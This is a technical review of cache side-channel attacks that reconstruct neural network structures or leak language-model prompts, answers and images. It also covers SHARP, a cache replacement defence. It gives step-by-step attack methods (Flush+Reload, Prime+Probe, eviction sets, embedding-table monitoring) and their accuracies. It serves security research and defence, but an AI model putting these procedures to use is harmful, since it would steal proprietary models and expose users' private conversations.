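Hong and colleagues developed DeepRecon at about the same time and tested it on the TensorFlow framework. The attacker uses Flush+Reload to monitor one cache line in each of the functions that carry out convolutional and fully connected layers, two activation functions, two kinds of pooling, and the additions at the ends of shortcuts. The attacker also monitors a function that runs at the start of each query, to separate one run of the network from the next.

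The attacker can wait for somebody else to use the network instead of sending queries itself, but it must share the framework's code in memory with the victim.

Hong and colleagues averaged the function counts from ten single queries. For VGG-19, they counted an average of 16.2 convolutional layers instead of 16, and 0.6 shortcut additions instead of 0. For ResNet-50, they counted 54.7 convolutional layers instead of 53. The errors across all eight attributes add up to 1.1 out of 62 operations for VGG-19 and 2.3 out of 173 for ResNet-50.

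These figures may understate the error because they compare the average count with the true one, so an extra operation counted in one run cancels out one missed in another. This could be why the paper's text gives higher averages, 2.6 and 3.1. The mistakes occurred in different places in each run, and the researchers found no pattern that would let an attacker filter them out. They attribute the mistakes to interference from other programs and to calls that happened just as the attacker was reloading the line.

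A sequence of layer types leaves out much of a network's structure. To reconstruct ResNet-50, Hong and colleagues matched the recorded sequence to the two standard blocks they knew ResNets consist of, one with four convolutional layers and one with three. They also trained decision trees, a simple kind of classifier, to recognise which of 13 published networks had produced a set of counts. The best tree made no mistakes, and the average accuracy was about 90%. Both methods identify designs that are already public, so a network built from a new kind of block would be much safer from DeepRecon.

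The two groups make fair criticisms of each other's methods. Yan and colleagues object that DeepRecon does not recover dimensions. Hong and colleagues reply that matrix multiplications reveal little about pooling and activation functions, and that an attacker can observe them through the cache only if they run on the CPU. When a GPU does the arithmetic, the CPU still runs the framework's functions, so they argue that DeepRecon would work then too.

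### Combining function calls with timing

*How to 0wn NAS in Your Spare Time* (Hong, Davinroy and colleagues, 2020) combines the two kinds of signal. (NAS is neural architecture search, in which a program designs the network.) The attacker again uses Flush+Reload on the framework's functions, but also records how long each operation takes and how often the multiplication routines run within it. The attack needs only one recording of one query.

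"How to 0wn the NAS in Your Spare Time" describes attacks on two designs from outside the standard families. MalConv reads the raw bytes of a program file to judge whether the program is malicious. ProxylessNAS-CPU is an image-recognition network that an automatic search produced for ordinary processors.

The attacker first lists every way the recorded operations could be connected. Most operations have one input, so they follow the one before. An addition or multiplication of two branches shows where the branches meet but not where they separated, so the attacker has to consider each possible starting point. This gave 20 candidates for MalConv.

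The attacker next eliminates candidates by size, using a table of times already measured for many layers of different dimensions on the same kind of hardware. Looking up the recorded times in this table gives possible dimensions for each layer. The attacker then checks whether those dimensions lead from the network's known input size to its known output size. Only one of the 20 candidates passed, and it was correct in every detail.

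ProxylessNAS-CPU has too many layers for the same procedure, so the attacker looked for short recurring sequences of operations and treated each one as a block. This left 180,224 possible arrangements of the network, which the size check again reduced to one, with no errors.

The elimination depends on many small clues. In one layer, for example, every filter reads just one input channel, and the number of multiplication calls roughly equals the number of channels. The recording contained 143 calls. Designers usually choose an even number of channels, so the layer probably had 142 or 144, and the actual number was 144.

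Hong and colleagues say that their attacker doesn't need to know the network's family, which is a real advance on earlier attacks. But the attacker must have the same version of the framework as the victim and share that code in memory. For ProxylessNAS-CPU, it must also know the search space, meaning the types of layer that the search could choose from and the rules for combining them. The attack can also recover a layer exactly only if the layer's dimensions are in its table of timings, which for MalConv covered eight possible numbers of channels and ten filter widths. An error rate of zero on two networks is impressive, but it doesn't show how well the attack would work on more unusual designs.

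Reconstructing ProxylessNAS-CPU took 12 hours on an ordinary processor. The original search for ProxylessNAS reportedly took 200 GPU hours, starting from an existing design. Hong and colleagues instead compare their attack with a 40,000 GPU-hour search from scratch, but that figure is for another network, NASNet. Stealing the network still takes less computation than searching for it, but the saving is smaller than their comparison suggests if the attacker could also start from a public design.

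### Attacks without shared code

The attacks described above require either code that the attacker and victim share or detailed knowledge of a library that the victim uses. GANRED, which Liu and Srivastava published in 2020, requires neither. The attacker uses Prime+Probe to record the victim's overall pattern of cache activity, then builds its own network and records that network's activity too. It changes its network step by step to reduce the difference between the two recordings. If the recordings match closely, the two networks probably have the same structure.

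Liu and Srivastava reported that GANRED recovered the exact structures of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, and of VGG-11, VGG-16 and VGG-19. All four are plain chains of layers, so the result is little evidence that GANRED would work on networks with shortcut connections. The method also assumes that the same layer leaves a similar trace in the attacker's network and in the victim's.

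That assumption fails if the victim compiles its network. A deep-learning compiler turns a network into a stand-alone program, with code written specially for each layer. The program doesn't call a shared library such as OpenBLAS, so an attacker has no common code to flush and no published library routine to analyse in advance. Similar layers in different networks may also get quite different code.

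*DeepCache* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) found that compiled networks still leak, for much the same reason as OpenBLAS. Compilers also use blocking, and they choose block sizes and loop order according to each layer's dimensions, so each kind of layer produces its own repeating pattern of cache activity.

DeepCache uses Prime+Probe to record cache activity and extracts two features, the shape of the repeating pattern and how often it repeats. One neural network, trained on noisy recordings of known layers, converts the pattern into a short list of numbers that should be similar whenever the layer is the same. A second network is trained to reconstruct ordinary stretches of a recording. Boundaries between repeats are rare, so it reconstructs them poorly, and the attacker uses these errors to locate the boundaries. DeepCache then looks for the closest match in a database of known layers,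 which gives the layer's type and dimensions.

The attacker needs to know which compiler the victim used, and the researchers assume that the victim left the compiler's optimisations on. They drew their data from 30 common image-recognition networks, which contained 372 layers and other operations. They tested the attack on VGG-16 and ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and kept both out of the training data. They compiled each network with both TVM and Glow, and ran the attack on an Intel Core i7-9700K with a 12-megabyte shared cache.

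| Compiler and network | Layer types, first-level cache | Dimensions, first-level cache | Layer types, shared cache | Dimensions, shared cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVM, ResNet-18 | 95.2% | 96.2% | 95.2% | 92.6% |
| TVM, VGG-16 | 88.2% | 89.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 71.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, VGG-16 | 81.3% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

The better results mostly come from the shared cache, which is surprising because attacks on the first-level cache, which require the attacker to run on the victim's core, are normally easier and less noisy. Liu, Yuan and colleagues suggest that the shared cache reveals more because it has more sets, although they monitored only 64 of them at a time. They traced most of the errors in the first-level attack to layers that used nearly every cache set all the time, which left almost no pattern to recognise. This happened more with Glow,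 which optimises less aggressively than TVM.

Like the timing tables, DeepCache can identify a layer correctly only if that layer is in its database. It would match a layer of unusual size to the wrong entry. Standard networks tend to reuse the same few layer sizes, so VGG-16 and ResNet-18 are easy tests even when the attacker hasn't seen those networks before.

DeepCache also doesn't directly reveal how the layers connect. As in Cache Telepathy, the attacker uses the dimensions to rule out impossible connections. For each network this reduced more than 10⁷ possible arrangements to a short list, with 16 left for VGG-16 and 80 for ResNet-18. So even where the table shows 100%, the attacker may still have several networks to choose from.

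### From a list of candidates to a copy

How useful a short list of candidates is depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who only wants to copy a network's behaviour can keep the candidate that performs best, and small errors in its structure matter little. Yan and colleagues explain that an attacker attempting membership inference has to combine the results from all the candidates, and a candidate that differs greatly from the victim can make the conclusions less accurate.

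None of these attacks recovers the weights. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* says that Cache Telepathy and DeepCache can accurately recover a network's "architecture and parameters", and it defines parameters as the weights and biases learned in training. This is wrong, or at least carelessly worded. Yan and colleagues present Cache Telepathy as a first step towards obtaining the weights by other means, and Liu, Yuan and colleagues say that DeepCache does not aim to steal them.

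Hong and colleagues tested whether weights leak the same way layer types do. They varied a network's inputs and weights while a tool recorded which lines of code ran. TensorFlow multiplied matrices the same way whatever the values were, so watching the code could not reveal the weights or inputs. They suspect that this limit applies to every cache attack that monitors a network's instructions.

DeepCache recovers how a network's weights are arranged in memory, which could help someone steal them. Compilers rearrange weights so that the processor can work on several at once. An attacker who obtained the raw bytes another way, such as by exploiting a defect in the memory chips, would need to know the arrangement to interpret them. Using the shared-cache attack, DeepCache identified the arrangement with 91.9% accuracy for ResNet-18 compiled with TVM and 100% accuracy in the other three tests.

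The attacker may also be able to download most of the weights. Many developers start with a public network, keep the weights of its early layers, and retrain only the last few. An attacker who can watch this training can use DeepRecon to identify the original network and count the layers being retrained. The other layers have the same weights as the public version. Hong and colleagues note that the attacker would still need some of the victim's training data to estimate the retrained weights.

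## Does the leak persist on current processors and with current models?

Cache Telepathy and its successors mostly reconstructed image-recognition networks on Intel processors that are now several generations old. Since then, much of the computation has moved to GPUs, and many widely used models are language models whose structure is public. Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that shared caches still leak on newer hardware, but attackers' aims have changed. Most of the recent attacks on models recover users' text or images, or the model's answers, rather than the network's structure.

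### Newer processors

Prime+Probe depends on eviction sets, which used to be slow to find. Liu and colleagues needed about 0.2 seconds for each set number, or nearly seven minutes for a cache with 2,048 of them. Speed matters because an eviction set stops working if the operating system moves the attacker's pages, and the attacker then has to start again. *Slice+Slice Baby* (Morgan, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for Intel processors that, according to its subtitle, works "in the Blink of an Eye". It describes the formula by which Intel's chips spread lines among cache slices as one of the main obstacles to finding eviction sets.

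Flush+Reload doesn't need eviction sets, but newer chips can interfere with it in other ways. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *I Know What You Said* that the standard version was not precise enough on Raptor Lake, a recent generation of Intel processors. They had to adapt it to evade the prefetchers, which load cache lines before a program requests them.

AMD's processors are harder to attack because their shared cache is exclusive, meaning that it holds only lines that the private caches don't. Filling a set in the shared cache does not remove the victim's private copies, so the usual method of making the victim's accesses observable fails. AMD's security bulletin *Last-Level Cache Attack* (2025) responds to ZenLeak, a paper that investigates Prime+Probe attacks on this design. AMD confirms that attackers cannot simply reuse methods for inclusive caches, and considers the new techniques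 similar to some it had already disclosed. In *SLAC*, Xu, Roy and colleagues (2026) credit ZenLeak with demonstrating leakage between cores. An attack on a network's structure needs such leakage, but researchers would still have to show that the signal is clear enough to count a library's loops.

AMD offers no new protection and repeats its standard advice to developers, which is to write programs whose running time, memory accesses and branches don't depend on secrets. This works for encryption, where a program can do the same steps for every key. It is harder to apply to a neural network whose dimensions are secret, because the dimensions determine how much work the program does. To hide them completely, the program would have to take as long on a small layer as on the largest one it might run.

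### Public clouds

Most experiments put the attacker and victim on a quiet machine that the researchers control. In *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible*, Zhao and colleagues instead attacked a program on Google Cloud Run, a commercial service that runs customers' code in short-lived containers. The victim was a vulnerable implementation of ECDSA, a digital signature scheme that uses a fresh secret number, the nonce, for every signature. An attacker who learns enough of the nonces' bits can calculate the signing key. The attack extracted a median of 81% of the nonce bits and took 19 seconds on average.

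Zhao and colleagues needed better techniques for every step. They used the second-level cache to narrow down the candidate addresses for an eviction set, and a binary search to prune the rest. They probed a set's lines in parallel to shorten each check. To find the victim's cache set amid the noise, they looked for peaks in the frequencies of each set's activity, since code that repeats at a regular rate produces a peak. Matrix multiplication is also regular, so the same search might find the packing routines of a numerical library, though the experiment doesn't test this.

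The attacker first has to get onto the victim's physical machine. *Everywhere All at Once* (2024) explains that this is especially hard in a public cloud because data centres keep growing and providers isolate customers in virtual private networks. In *From Colocation to Exfiltration*, Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2025) report that cloud vendors remain sceptical about the attacks, particularly about whether an attacker can reach the right machine and overcome the noise. The Cloud Run result is good evidence against that scepticism for one service and one kind of victim, but it is weaker evidence for attacks on neural networks, where the attacker has to follow a long computation.

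### Watching a GPU from the processor

When a GPU does the arithmetic, the processor no longer runs the packing routines, so an attacker using Cache Telepathy has nothing to count. But in some computers the GPU and the processor cores are on one chip and share a cache. Xu and colleagues studied Apple's first M-series chip, the M1, whose system-level cache serves both the processor and the GPU. The cache has 4,096 sets of 16 ways and uses 128-byte lines, so it holds 8 mebibytes.

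Earlier attacks on this cache measured only how much of it the GPU was using, which is enough to recognise a website. SLAC monitors individual sets, and Xu and colleagues say it is the first attack to do so from the processor against a GPU. It works because the M1 caches processor and GPU data differently. Lines the processor loads go into its private caches and reach the system-level cache only when the second-level cache evicts them. Lines the GPU reads go straight into the system-level cache, where they displace others.

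The GPU therefore leaves a clear trace, but an attacker on the processor has to fill the shared cache indirectly:

1. The attacker loads 65,536 of its own lines, enough to fill all 4,096 sets. The earlier ones spill into the system-level cache, but many recent ones stay in the second-level cache.
2. The attacker loads more lines that compete for the same places in the second-level cache. These push the rest of the first group into the system-level cache.
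3. The GPU runs the victim's operation.
4. The attacker times a read of each line in the first group, and counts how many of the 16 lines in each set are missing.

The second step would need about 98,000 lines if the first group were spread over the whole second-level cache. Xu and colleagues cut this to 6,144 by choosing addresses that use a sixteenth of the cache's sets. They could not use fewer sets because the first group would then span 16,384 memory pages, and at that scale macOS moves pages so often that the eviction sets stop working. Filling the cache takes about 7 milliseconds and checking it takes about 5. If the attacker can also run code on the GPU, filling takes 0.7 milliseconds and the results are less noisy.

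Xu and colleagues built two attacks with this method. One targets graph neural networks, which process linked items, such as the members of a social network. To answer a query about one member, the neural network reads the data of everyone linked to that member, so the cache sets it uses reveal the links. With the processor alone, the attacker recovered 90% to 98% of the links in five public datasets, and 87% to nearly 100% of the links it reported were real. "Graph structure" here means the links in the data, not the network's layers.

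That attack is also slow. Xu and colleagues averaged up to 4,000 runs per query to remove the noise. At 12 milliseconds a run, 4,000 runs take at least 48 seconds. If every query needed that many, querying all 2,708 members of the smallest dataset would take about a day and a half.

The other attack recovers text. A language model starts by looking up each token, which is a word or piece of a word, in an embedding table. The table has a row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, so the row that the GPU reads identifies the token. In the two small models that Xu and colleagues tested, TinyLlama and GPT-2 Medium, each row covers a fixed block of cache sets. But there are only 128 or 256 such blocks, so many tokens share each one.

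To read a model's answer, the attacker considered only the 3,000 most common tokens, which left an average of about 23 candidates per block for TinyLlama and 12 for GPT-2 Medium. It identified the right block about 99% of the time, then used its own copy of the model to pick the most likely candidate given the text so far. It got 71% to 85% of the tokens right with the processor alone and 76% to 89% with access to the GPU. These figures overstate how much the cache discloses, because a copy of the model would guess some of the tokens correctly without the cache data.

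The attacker could also identify a keyword in the user's prompt if the keyword came from a known list of 1,000 diseases or 100 stock-market symbols. This worked 76% to 81% of the time from the processor and 91% to 95% with the GPU.

SLAC does not recover network structure, and the text attack assumes that the attacker already has the model. SLAC's timing would also be poorly suited to counting loops. Yan and colleagues checked their two cache lines every 2,000 cycles, which is about a microsecond or less on a modern processor. One round of SLAC takes about 12,000 times as long because it covers the whole cache. An attacker could check a few cache sets much faster, but would need to know which sets reveal the boundaries between layers, and Xu and colleagues did not look for these.

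All the tests used the M1. Xu and colleagues expect the attack to work on the M1 Pro, M1 Max and M2 after recalibration. They are less sure about the M3, which manages GPU memory differently.

### From structure to text

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights and structure. If someone runs such a model on a laptop, only the conversation is private, so another program on the laptop gains nothing by reconstructing the model's layers.

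The attacker in Gao and colleagues' study does not need to recover the network's structure, because the attack begins with opening the model file. The attacker maps the file into its own memory, and the operating system gives it the same physical pages that the victim is using. It can then use Flush+Reload on the embedding table, monitoring one cache line in every row to see which tokens the victim uses. Popular programs for running models locally look up embeddings on the CPU by default, even when they send the other layers to a GPU.

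The cache alone reveals an incomplete and partly scrambled text. A model produces its answer one token at a time and feeds each token back in, so the timing of the lookups gives the order of the answer's tokens. But it processes the whole prompt at once, so the attacker sees the prompt's tokens in no particular order. Noise also removes some tokens and adds others. Gao and colleagues trained one language model to clean up the answer, using the timing of the tokens, since real ones arrive at regular intervals and false ones at random. A second model uses the answer to infer what prompt could have led to it, and orders the prompt's tokens accordingly. They made the training data by deleting and inserting tokens in public text, so they never had to observe the victim in advance.

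They measured the result by edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Against llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models locally, the recovered answers differed from the originals by 5.2% on average and the recovered prompts by 17.3%. Cosine similarity, which they used to compare meaning, was 98.7% for one and 98.0% for the other. (The paper's abstract and introduction disagree about which is which.)

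Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detokenization Leaks* that earlier attacks depend on conditions many computers don't meet, such as shared model data or an embedding lookup on the processor. They target a later step that is hard to avoid. A model outputs each token as a number, which the processor has to convert to readable text by looking it up in another table. Each token's entry has its own place in memory, so each lookup uses particular cache sets.

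The attacker monitors these lookups with Prime+Probe, which doesn't require shared data. The signal is very faint because one lookup touches only a small part of the cache. To time the measurements precisely, the attacker uses Flush+Reload on the shared-library code that performs the lookup. The attacker groups tokens with similar cache patterns, and so recovers a sequence of groups rather than words. A language model then turns the sequence into text.

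The attacker must first learn the patterns by sending its own prompts to the victim's model. Local servers such as Ollama allow any program on the computer to do this. The patterns remain valid until the server restarts, because the table does not move before then. Weiss and colleagues tested the attack on a laptop and a desktop with general, medical and programming conversations. They also tested it on OpenClaw, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for its user. They report that the recovered text kept the meaning of the original.

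Weiss and colleagues call the attack more universal than earlier ones, but it replaces some assumptions with others. It uses Prime+Probe on the first-level cache, so the attacker has to share a core with the victim. This is possible with simultaneous multithreading, which lets one core run two programs at once. Many computers have it on by default, and Weiss and colleagues cite a 25% to 35% performance loss from turning it off. Because the measurement happens inside one core, a more secure last-level cache would not prevent it.

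Images can leak as well. Hadad and Guri (2026), in *Shape and Substance*, studied vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Older ones resized every picture to the same square, so they did the same amount of work each time. Newer ones keep the picture's proportions by cutting it into a grid and processing each piece along with a reduced copy of the whole. A grid of m by n pieces therefore takes

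m × n + 1

rounds of work, which is three for a tall picture cut into 1 × 2 pieces and five for a square one cut into 2 × 2. In their tests on an Intel desktop, square pictures took about 2.3 times as long as rectangular ones, and the running times never overlapped. An attacker could tell the two apart every time just by noting how long the processor was busy, so this part isn't a cache attack at all.

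Hadad and Guri guessed the content by counting misses in the last-level cache. Dense pictures such as X-rays cause more misses than pages of text. The researchers read the misses from the processor's built-in performance counters instead of timing their own accesses. Some Linux systems block ordinary programs from using these counters. The signal was clearer on the Intel test machine, which has a 30-megabyte shared cache, than on the AMD desktop, which has 64 megabytes. They found that a larger cache reduces the leak.

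The attacks by Gao and colleagues, Weiss and colleagues, and Hadad and Guri reveal how somebody is using a model, but none recovers the number, type or dimensions of its layers.

### What the accuracies measure

Fayolle and colleagues give good reasons not to rank these attacks by their percentages. Their review stops at papers from 2024, but the problems it describes also apply to the newer attacks. One problem is that some researchers measure errors by edit distance, while others compare two sequences position by position. If an attacker recovers a 100-token answer perfectly except for missing the first token, the edit distance is 1%, but a comparison by position counts nearly all the later tokens as wrong because each is one place out.

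Gao and colleagues report edit distance, while Xu and colleagues report the share of tokens that the attacker recovered correctly. The tasks also differ in how often a random guess would be right, which is 1% of the time for identifying a stock symbol from a list of 100 and 50% for distinguishing square pictures from rectangular ones. The 100% for picture shapes is therefore not more impressive than the 95% for stock symbols. Fayolle and colleagues also warn against comparing results from a controlled laboratory with results from a cloud, so the 81% from Google Cloud Run cannot be compared with any of the other results.

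In their review, Fayolle and colleagues are more lenient about testing on a single machine. They don't fault researchers who study a feature of one chip, such as the M1, for testing only that chip, unless the researchers claim that the attack works more widely. By that standard, SLAC is sound evidence about the M1, but its broader claims about Apple's M-series still need testing.

### Could the same methods reconstruct a language model?

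Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are built mainly from fully connected layers and attention, a step in which the model weighs earlier tokens. None of these recent attacks recovers a transformer's dimensions through a processor's cache. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, which covers research from 2020 to 2025, gives DeepCache and Cache Telepathy as its examples of recovering structure through the cache, and both deal with convolutional networks. It lists threats to transformers as a direction for future work.

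The closest recent result exploits the matrix multiplication unit, AMX, in recent Intel server processors rather than the cache. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) shows that timing this unit can reveal which parts of a mixture-of-experts model are in use. In these models, which include many large ones, some layers contain several alternative sub-networks, called experts, and only some of them are used for each token. AMX powers down in stages when idle, and waking it can take up to 20,000 cycles, so an attacker on the same core can time its own use of the unit to tell how recently the victim used it. In the paper's test, this identified the chosen expert every time. The method requires experts that leave the unit in different states, for example because some are larger than others. It reveals which expert handled an input, but not how many experts there are or how large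 each one is.

In principle, counting loops should work on a transformer too, since a fully connected layer is a single matrix multiplication. With the OpenBLAS constants from Yan and colleagues' machine, a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 neurons would run the middle loop 2,048/256 = 8 times, with 86 calls to oncopy in each pass. A count of 86 would mean the layer has between 2,041 and 2,064 neurons, and the only multiple of 64 in that range is 2,048. The number of rows, m, would be the number of tokens, which the attacker doesn't need to know.

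The attacker would probably have to make this measurement while the model processes the prompt. When the model generates an answer one token at a time, m is 1. Software generally skips packing then, because packing is only worthwhile if the program reuses the packed numbers, so there would be no packing calls to count. Programs for running language models locally also tend to store the weights in compressed formats and multiply them with their own code instead of OpenBLAS. An attacker would first have to analyse that code and find its block sizes, as Yan and colleagues did for MKL.

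## How does SHARP choose which cache line to evict?

Prime+Probe, Flush+Reload and Evict+Reload all begin by removing a victim's line from the victim's private cache. Yan, Gopireddy and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to prevent this in *Secure Hierarchy-Aware Cache Replacement Policy (SHARP)*. If the attacker can't force a line out of another core's private cache, the victim keeps using its private copy, nothing changes in the shared cache, and every round of the attack gives the same result.

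SHARP is a replacement policy for inclusive shared caches. Ordinary policies are easy to exploit because, as Yan points out, they track only hits and misses in the shared cache and ignore hits in the private caches. A least-recently-used policy can therefore rank one of the victim's busiest lines as the oldest in the set and evict it first.

### The three steps

When a core requests a new line and the set is full, SHARP chooses a line to evict as follows:

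1. It goes through the set in the order in which the ordinary policy would evict the lines, and evicts the first line that no private cache holds. No core loses a private copy.
2. If every line has a private copy somewhere, it goes through the set again and evicts the first line that only the requesting core holds. That core may lose a private copy, but no other core does.
3. If there is no such line either, it adds one to the requesting core's alarm count and evicts a line at random. Another core may then lose a private copy.

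If any core's alarm count reaches a threshold, the processor interrupts the operating system to report suspicious activity. The threshold has to be above zero because ordinary programs occasionally reach Step 3 too.

Most sets should contain a line that Step 1 can evict, because the shared cache is much larger than the private ones. On the machine Yan simulated, each core adds 2 megabytes to the shared cache and has 320 kilobytes of private cache. The private caches can therefore hold copies of at most 16% of the shared lines, or two to three of the 16 ways in an average set.

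SHARP doesn't reserve any part of the cache, so a program can still use every way of every set if other programs leave room. Programmers don't have to change their code or mark which data is secret. But the policy distinguishes between cores, not programs, so it doesn't protect against an attacker that shares the victim's core.

### Finding out which cores hold a line

Steps 1 and 2 depend on knowing which private caches contain a line. Since the Nehalem generation, the shared caches in Intel's processors have kept an approximate record of this in core valid bits, which are stored with each line, one per core. A core has no private copy of the line if its bit is clear, but may have one if the bit is set.

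The uncertainty arises because private caches discard some lines without notifying the shared cache. When a private cache evicts a line that the program has changed, it has to send the new contents on. When the program has only read the line, the shared cache already has the same contents, so the private cache drops its copy and the bit stays set. For example, a core that reads a megabyte of data brings in 16,384 lines, but a 256-kilobyte second-level cache has room for only 4,096 of them. The bits still show the core as holding all 16,384, so about three quarters of them are out of date.

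A stale bit can only make SHARP protect a line that doesn't need it, so these errors don't expose the victim's private copies to Steps 1 and 2. But they make Steps 2 and 3 more frequent. A program may have to evict its own useful lines while the set contains unused ones, or it may trigger a false alarm.

To correct stale bits, the shared cache can query the private caches. Yan compares three kinds of design:

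| Version | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cvb | Core valid bits | Core valid bits |
| query | Core valid bits | A query for each line examined |
| SHARP1 to SHARP4 | Core valid bits | Queries for at most the first one to four lines, then core valid bits |

In Step 2 of the query version, the shared cache goes through the lines in order. For each line, it queries the cores whose bits are set and updates the bits from their replies. If the replies show that no core has the line, or that only the requesting core does, SHARP evicts it. Otherwise, SHARP treats the line as just used, which moves it to the back of the order and avoids querying it again soon.

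The processor can usually do this while it waits for main memory to deliver the new line. On the simulated machine, memory takes 50 nanoseconds, or 125 clock cycles. A query takes three cycles to reach a private cache and the reply takes three to return, plus the time to look up the line. The cache must finish one query before it starts the next for the same set, so querying all 16 lines would take 96 cycles for the messages alone. On a chip with more cores, the messages would have further to travel and would compete with other traffic.

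SHARP1 to SHARP4 avoid this delay by limiting the number of queries to the number in their names. Yan found that the first query usually identified a line to evict, so the limit rarely affects speed. The recommended version is SHARP4, largely because it causes few false alarms.

SHARP needs little extra hardware. An Intel chip already has the core valid bits, so it would need two new kinds of message (a query and a reply), more logic in the cache controller, and the alarm counters. Chaudhuri (2021), in *Zero Inclusion Victim*, describes an alternative in which private caches report every eviction, including evictions of unchanged lines. This requires a short message for each eviction, but it keeps the chip's directory up to date, so SHARP could look up a line there instead of sending queries.

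### An eight-way example

Yan illustrates the policy with a shared cache that has eight ways per set and private caches that have four. The victim runs on core 0 and has loaded a line V. The attacker runs on core 1 and has loaded four lines, A1 to A4, that map to the same shared set. Three of the set's ways are still empty.

The attacker now reads A5, A6, A7 and A8. The first three fill the empty ways. A least-recently-used policy would evict V, the oldest line, to make room for A8. SHARP skips V because core 0 has a private copy.

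The next oldest line is A1. Assume the attacker's lines also compete for one four-line set in its private cache. That set now holds A4 to A7, so A1 has no private copy and SHARP evicts it in Step 1. If the core valid bits are stale and still show that core 1 holds A1, Step 1 finds no line to evict, but Step 2 evicts A1 because no other core appears to hold it. The attacker displaces only its own lines, however many more it reads. Its timed read of V hits whether or not the victim has used V in the meantime.

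An attacker with several threads can get further. Suppose it has threads on cores 1, 2 and 3. Core 1 has loaded A1 to A4, and core 2 has loaded B1 to B3. These seven lines and V fill the set, and each has a copy in a core's private cache.

If core 2 requests another line, SHARP evicts one of B1 to B3 in Step 2. If core 1 requests one, SHARP evicts one of A1 to A4 in the same way. Core 3 has no line in the set. When it requests a line C1, Steps 1 and 2 both fail, so SHARP adds one to core 3's alarm count and evicts one of the eight lines at random, which gives the attacker a one-in-eight chance of evicting V.

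An attack needs to evict V repeatedly, so one random eviction of V is of little use. Core 3 now has C1 in the set, so its next request will displace C1. To force another random eviction, the threads have to coordinate so that one of them has no line in the set when it makes its request. Each attempt that reaches Step 3 also brings the core closer to the alarm threshold.

Here the hardware has accurate information about the private caches. The rules imply that stale bits would make the attack easier, because it would then need only two threads. Core 1 could load A1 to A7 by itself, and its bit would stay set for all seven lines even though its private cache has room for only four. A request from core 2 would then go to Step 3. SHARP4 would avoid this by querying core 1 about A1, finding no private copy, and evicting A1. SHARP1 might not, because it could use its only query on V. Queries are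 mainly meant to improve performance, but they also make it harder for an attacker to reach Step 3.

### Restricting the flush instruction

A new replacement policy has no effect on Flush+Reload, because clflush removes a line from the caches whether or not the set is full. SHARP therefore also prevents ordinary programs from using clflush on memory pages they lack permission to write to.

Yan argues that legitimate programs don't need to flush read-only pages. They need to flush a line only when the cached version may be newer than the one in main memory, for instance when a program communicates with a device through memory or modifies its own code. An ordinary program can't change a read-only page, so the cached version is never newer. The operating system can still flush any page, as it must when it moves pages from memory to disk.

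The code of a shared library is normally in pages that programs can execute but not write to. If the attacker tries to flush a line of OpenBLAS that the victim is using, the processor raises an exception and leaves the line in the cache.

When the operating system merges pages with identical contents, it marks them as copy-on-write, so programs share one copy until one of them tries to change it. Under SHARP, when an attacker tries to flush a line in such a page, the system gives the attacker a separate copy. Later flushes affect only that copy, and the victim's line stays in the cache.

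The restriction on flushing would achieve little without the new replacement policy, because an attacker who can't flush V could still use Evict+Reload. The policy would also achieve little without the restriction, because an attacker who could flush library code wouldn't need to cause evictions. The restriction doesn't cover memory that both programs are allowed to write to, but operating systems don't normally put library code there.

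### Two attacks in simulation

Yan tested SHARP4 against two attacks in a simulator that models a complete computer, including its operating system, cycle by cycle. Both attacks used Evict+Reload, with the victim on one core and the attacker on another. The setup made the attacks easier by letting the attacker map the victim's program or library into its own memory, so the two shared the relevant lines, and look up physical addresses in a Linux system file instead of finding an eviction set by timing. In each round, the attacker read its 16 conflicting lines twice to make sure that an ordinary cache would evict the target.

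The first target was GnuPG 1.4.13, the encryption program whose squarings and multiplications reveal the bits of a secret key. The attacker observed 10,000 time slots of 5,000 cycles each, a total of 20 milliseconds at the simulated machine's speed. In each slot, it evicted and reloaded the first cache line of the squaring function and of the multiplication function.

With an ordinary replacement policy, the reloads showed the order of the operations. The attacker missed a few calls because its eviction came just after the victim's access, but it could still recover most of the key.

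Under SHARP4, the victim's first calls brought both lines into its private cache. The attacker could not evict them after that, so every reload was a hit. The recording shows a squaring and a multiplication in every slot, so it contains no information about the key.

The other target was Poppler, a library that displays and converts PDF files. The victim used it to convert a PDF to PostScript, an older format for printing. The attacker monitored the entry points of four functions, which show text, move the text position, set the font and start a new line. Poppler calls these functions in different orders and at different rates for different documents, so the sequence of calls can identify the document.

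Hornby and colleagues designed the original attack. They recorded the fingerprints of known files in advance, then searched for the one with the smallest edit distance from the victim's fingerprint. According to Yan, they could reliably identify 127 files on a real machine. The simulated version used slots of 10,000 cycles. With the ordinary policy, the four functions produced a clear pattern. Under SHARP4, all four reloads hit in every slot, so every document would have the same fingerprint.

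These results confirm SHARP's premise for a single attacking thread and a few lines that the victim uses often, but they are weaker evidence for the rest of the design. The attacks didn't use clflush, so only argument, not testing, supports restricting it. Neither test involved a group of threads coordinating to reach Step 3. The tests also left out Prime+Probe, although SHARP should block it too, because the first step of Prime+Probe also has to evict the victim's line. In the 2017 paper, Yan and colleagues claim that SHARP defends against all existing attacks between cores on a shared cache, which is much broader than what these two tests establish.

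### Other replacement rules

Engineers had already tried to reduce the number of inclusion victims, but for speed rather than security, since a core has to refetch any line that is removed while it is still using it. Chaudhuri summarises three remedies from a proposal called temporal locality-aware (TLA) cache management. In one, private caches send the shared cache messages identifying the lines they are using, which creates a lot of traffic. In another, the shared cache removes the private copies of the line next due for eviction, then checks whether a core requests that line again.

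The third and most effective remedy, query-based selection, is similar to SHARP. Before evicting a line, the shared cache checks whether any private cache holds it, and if one does, moves on to the next line. But if all the lines in the set have private copies, it evicts the least recently used one. An attacker who had filled the rest of the set with lines held by its own threads could therefore evict V every time without triggering an alarm. Under SHARP, the same attacker would first displace its own lines, and would at best get a random eviction that adds to the alarm count.

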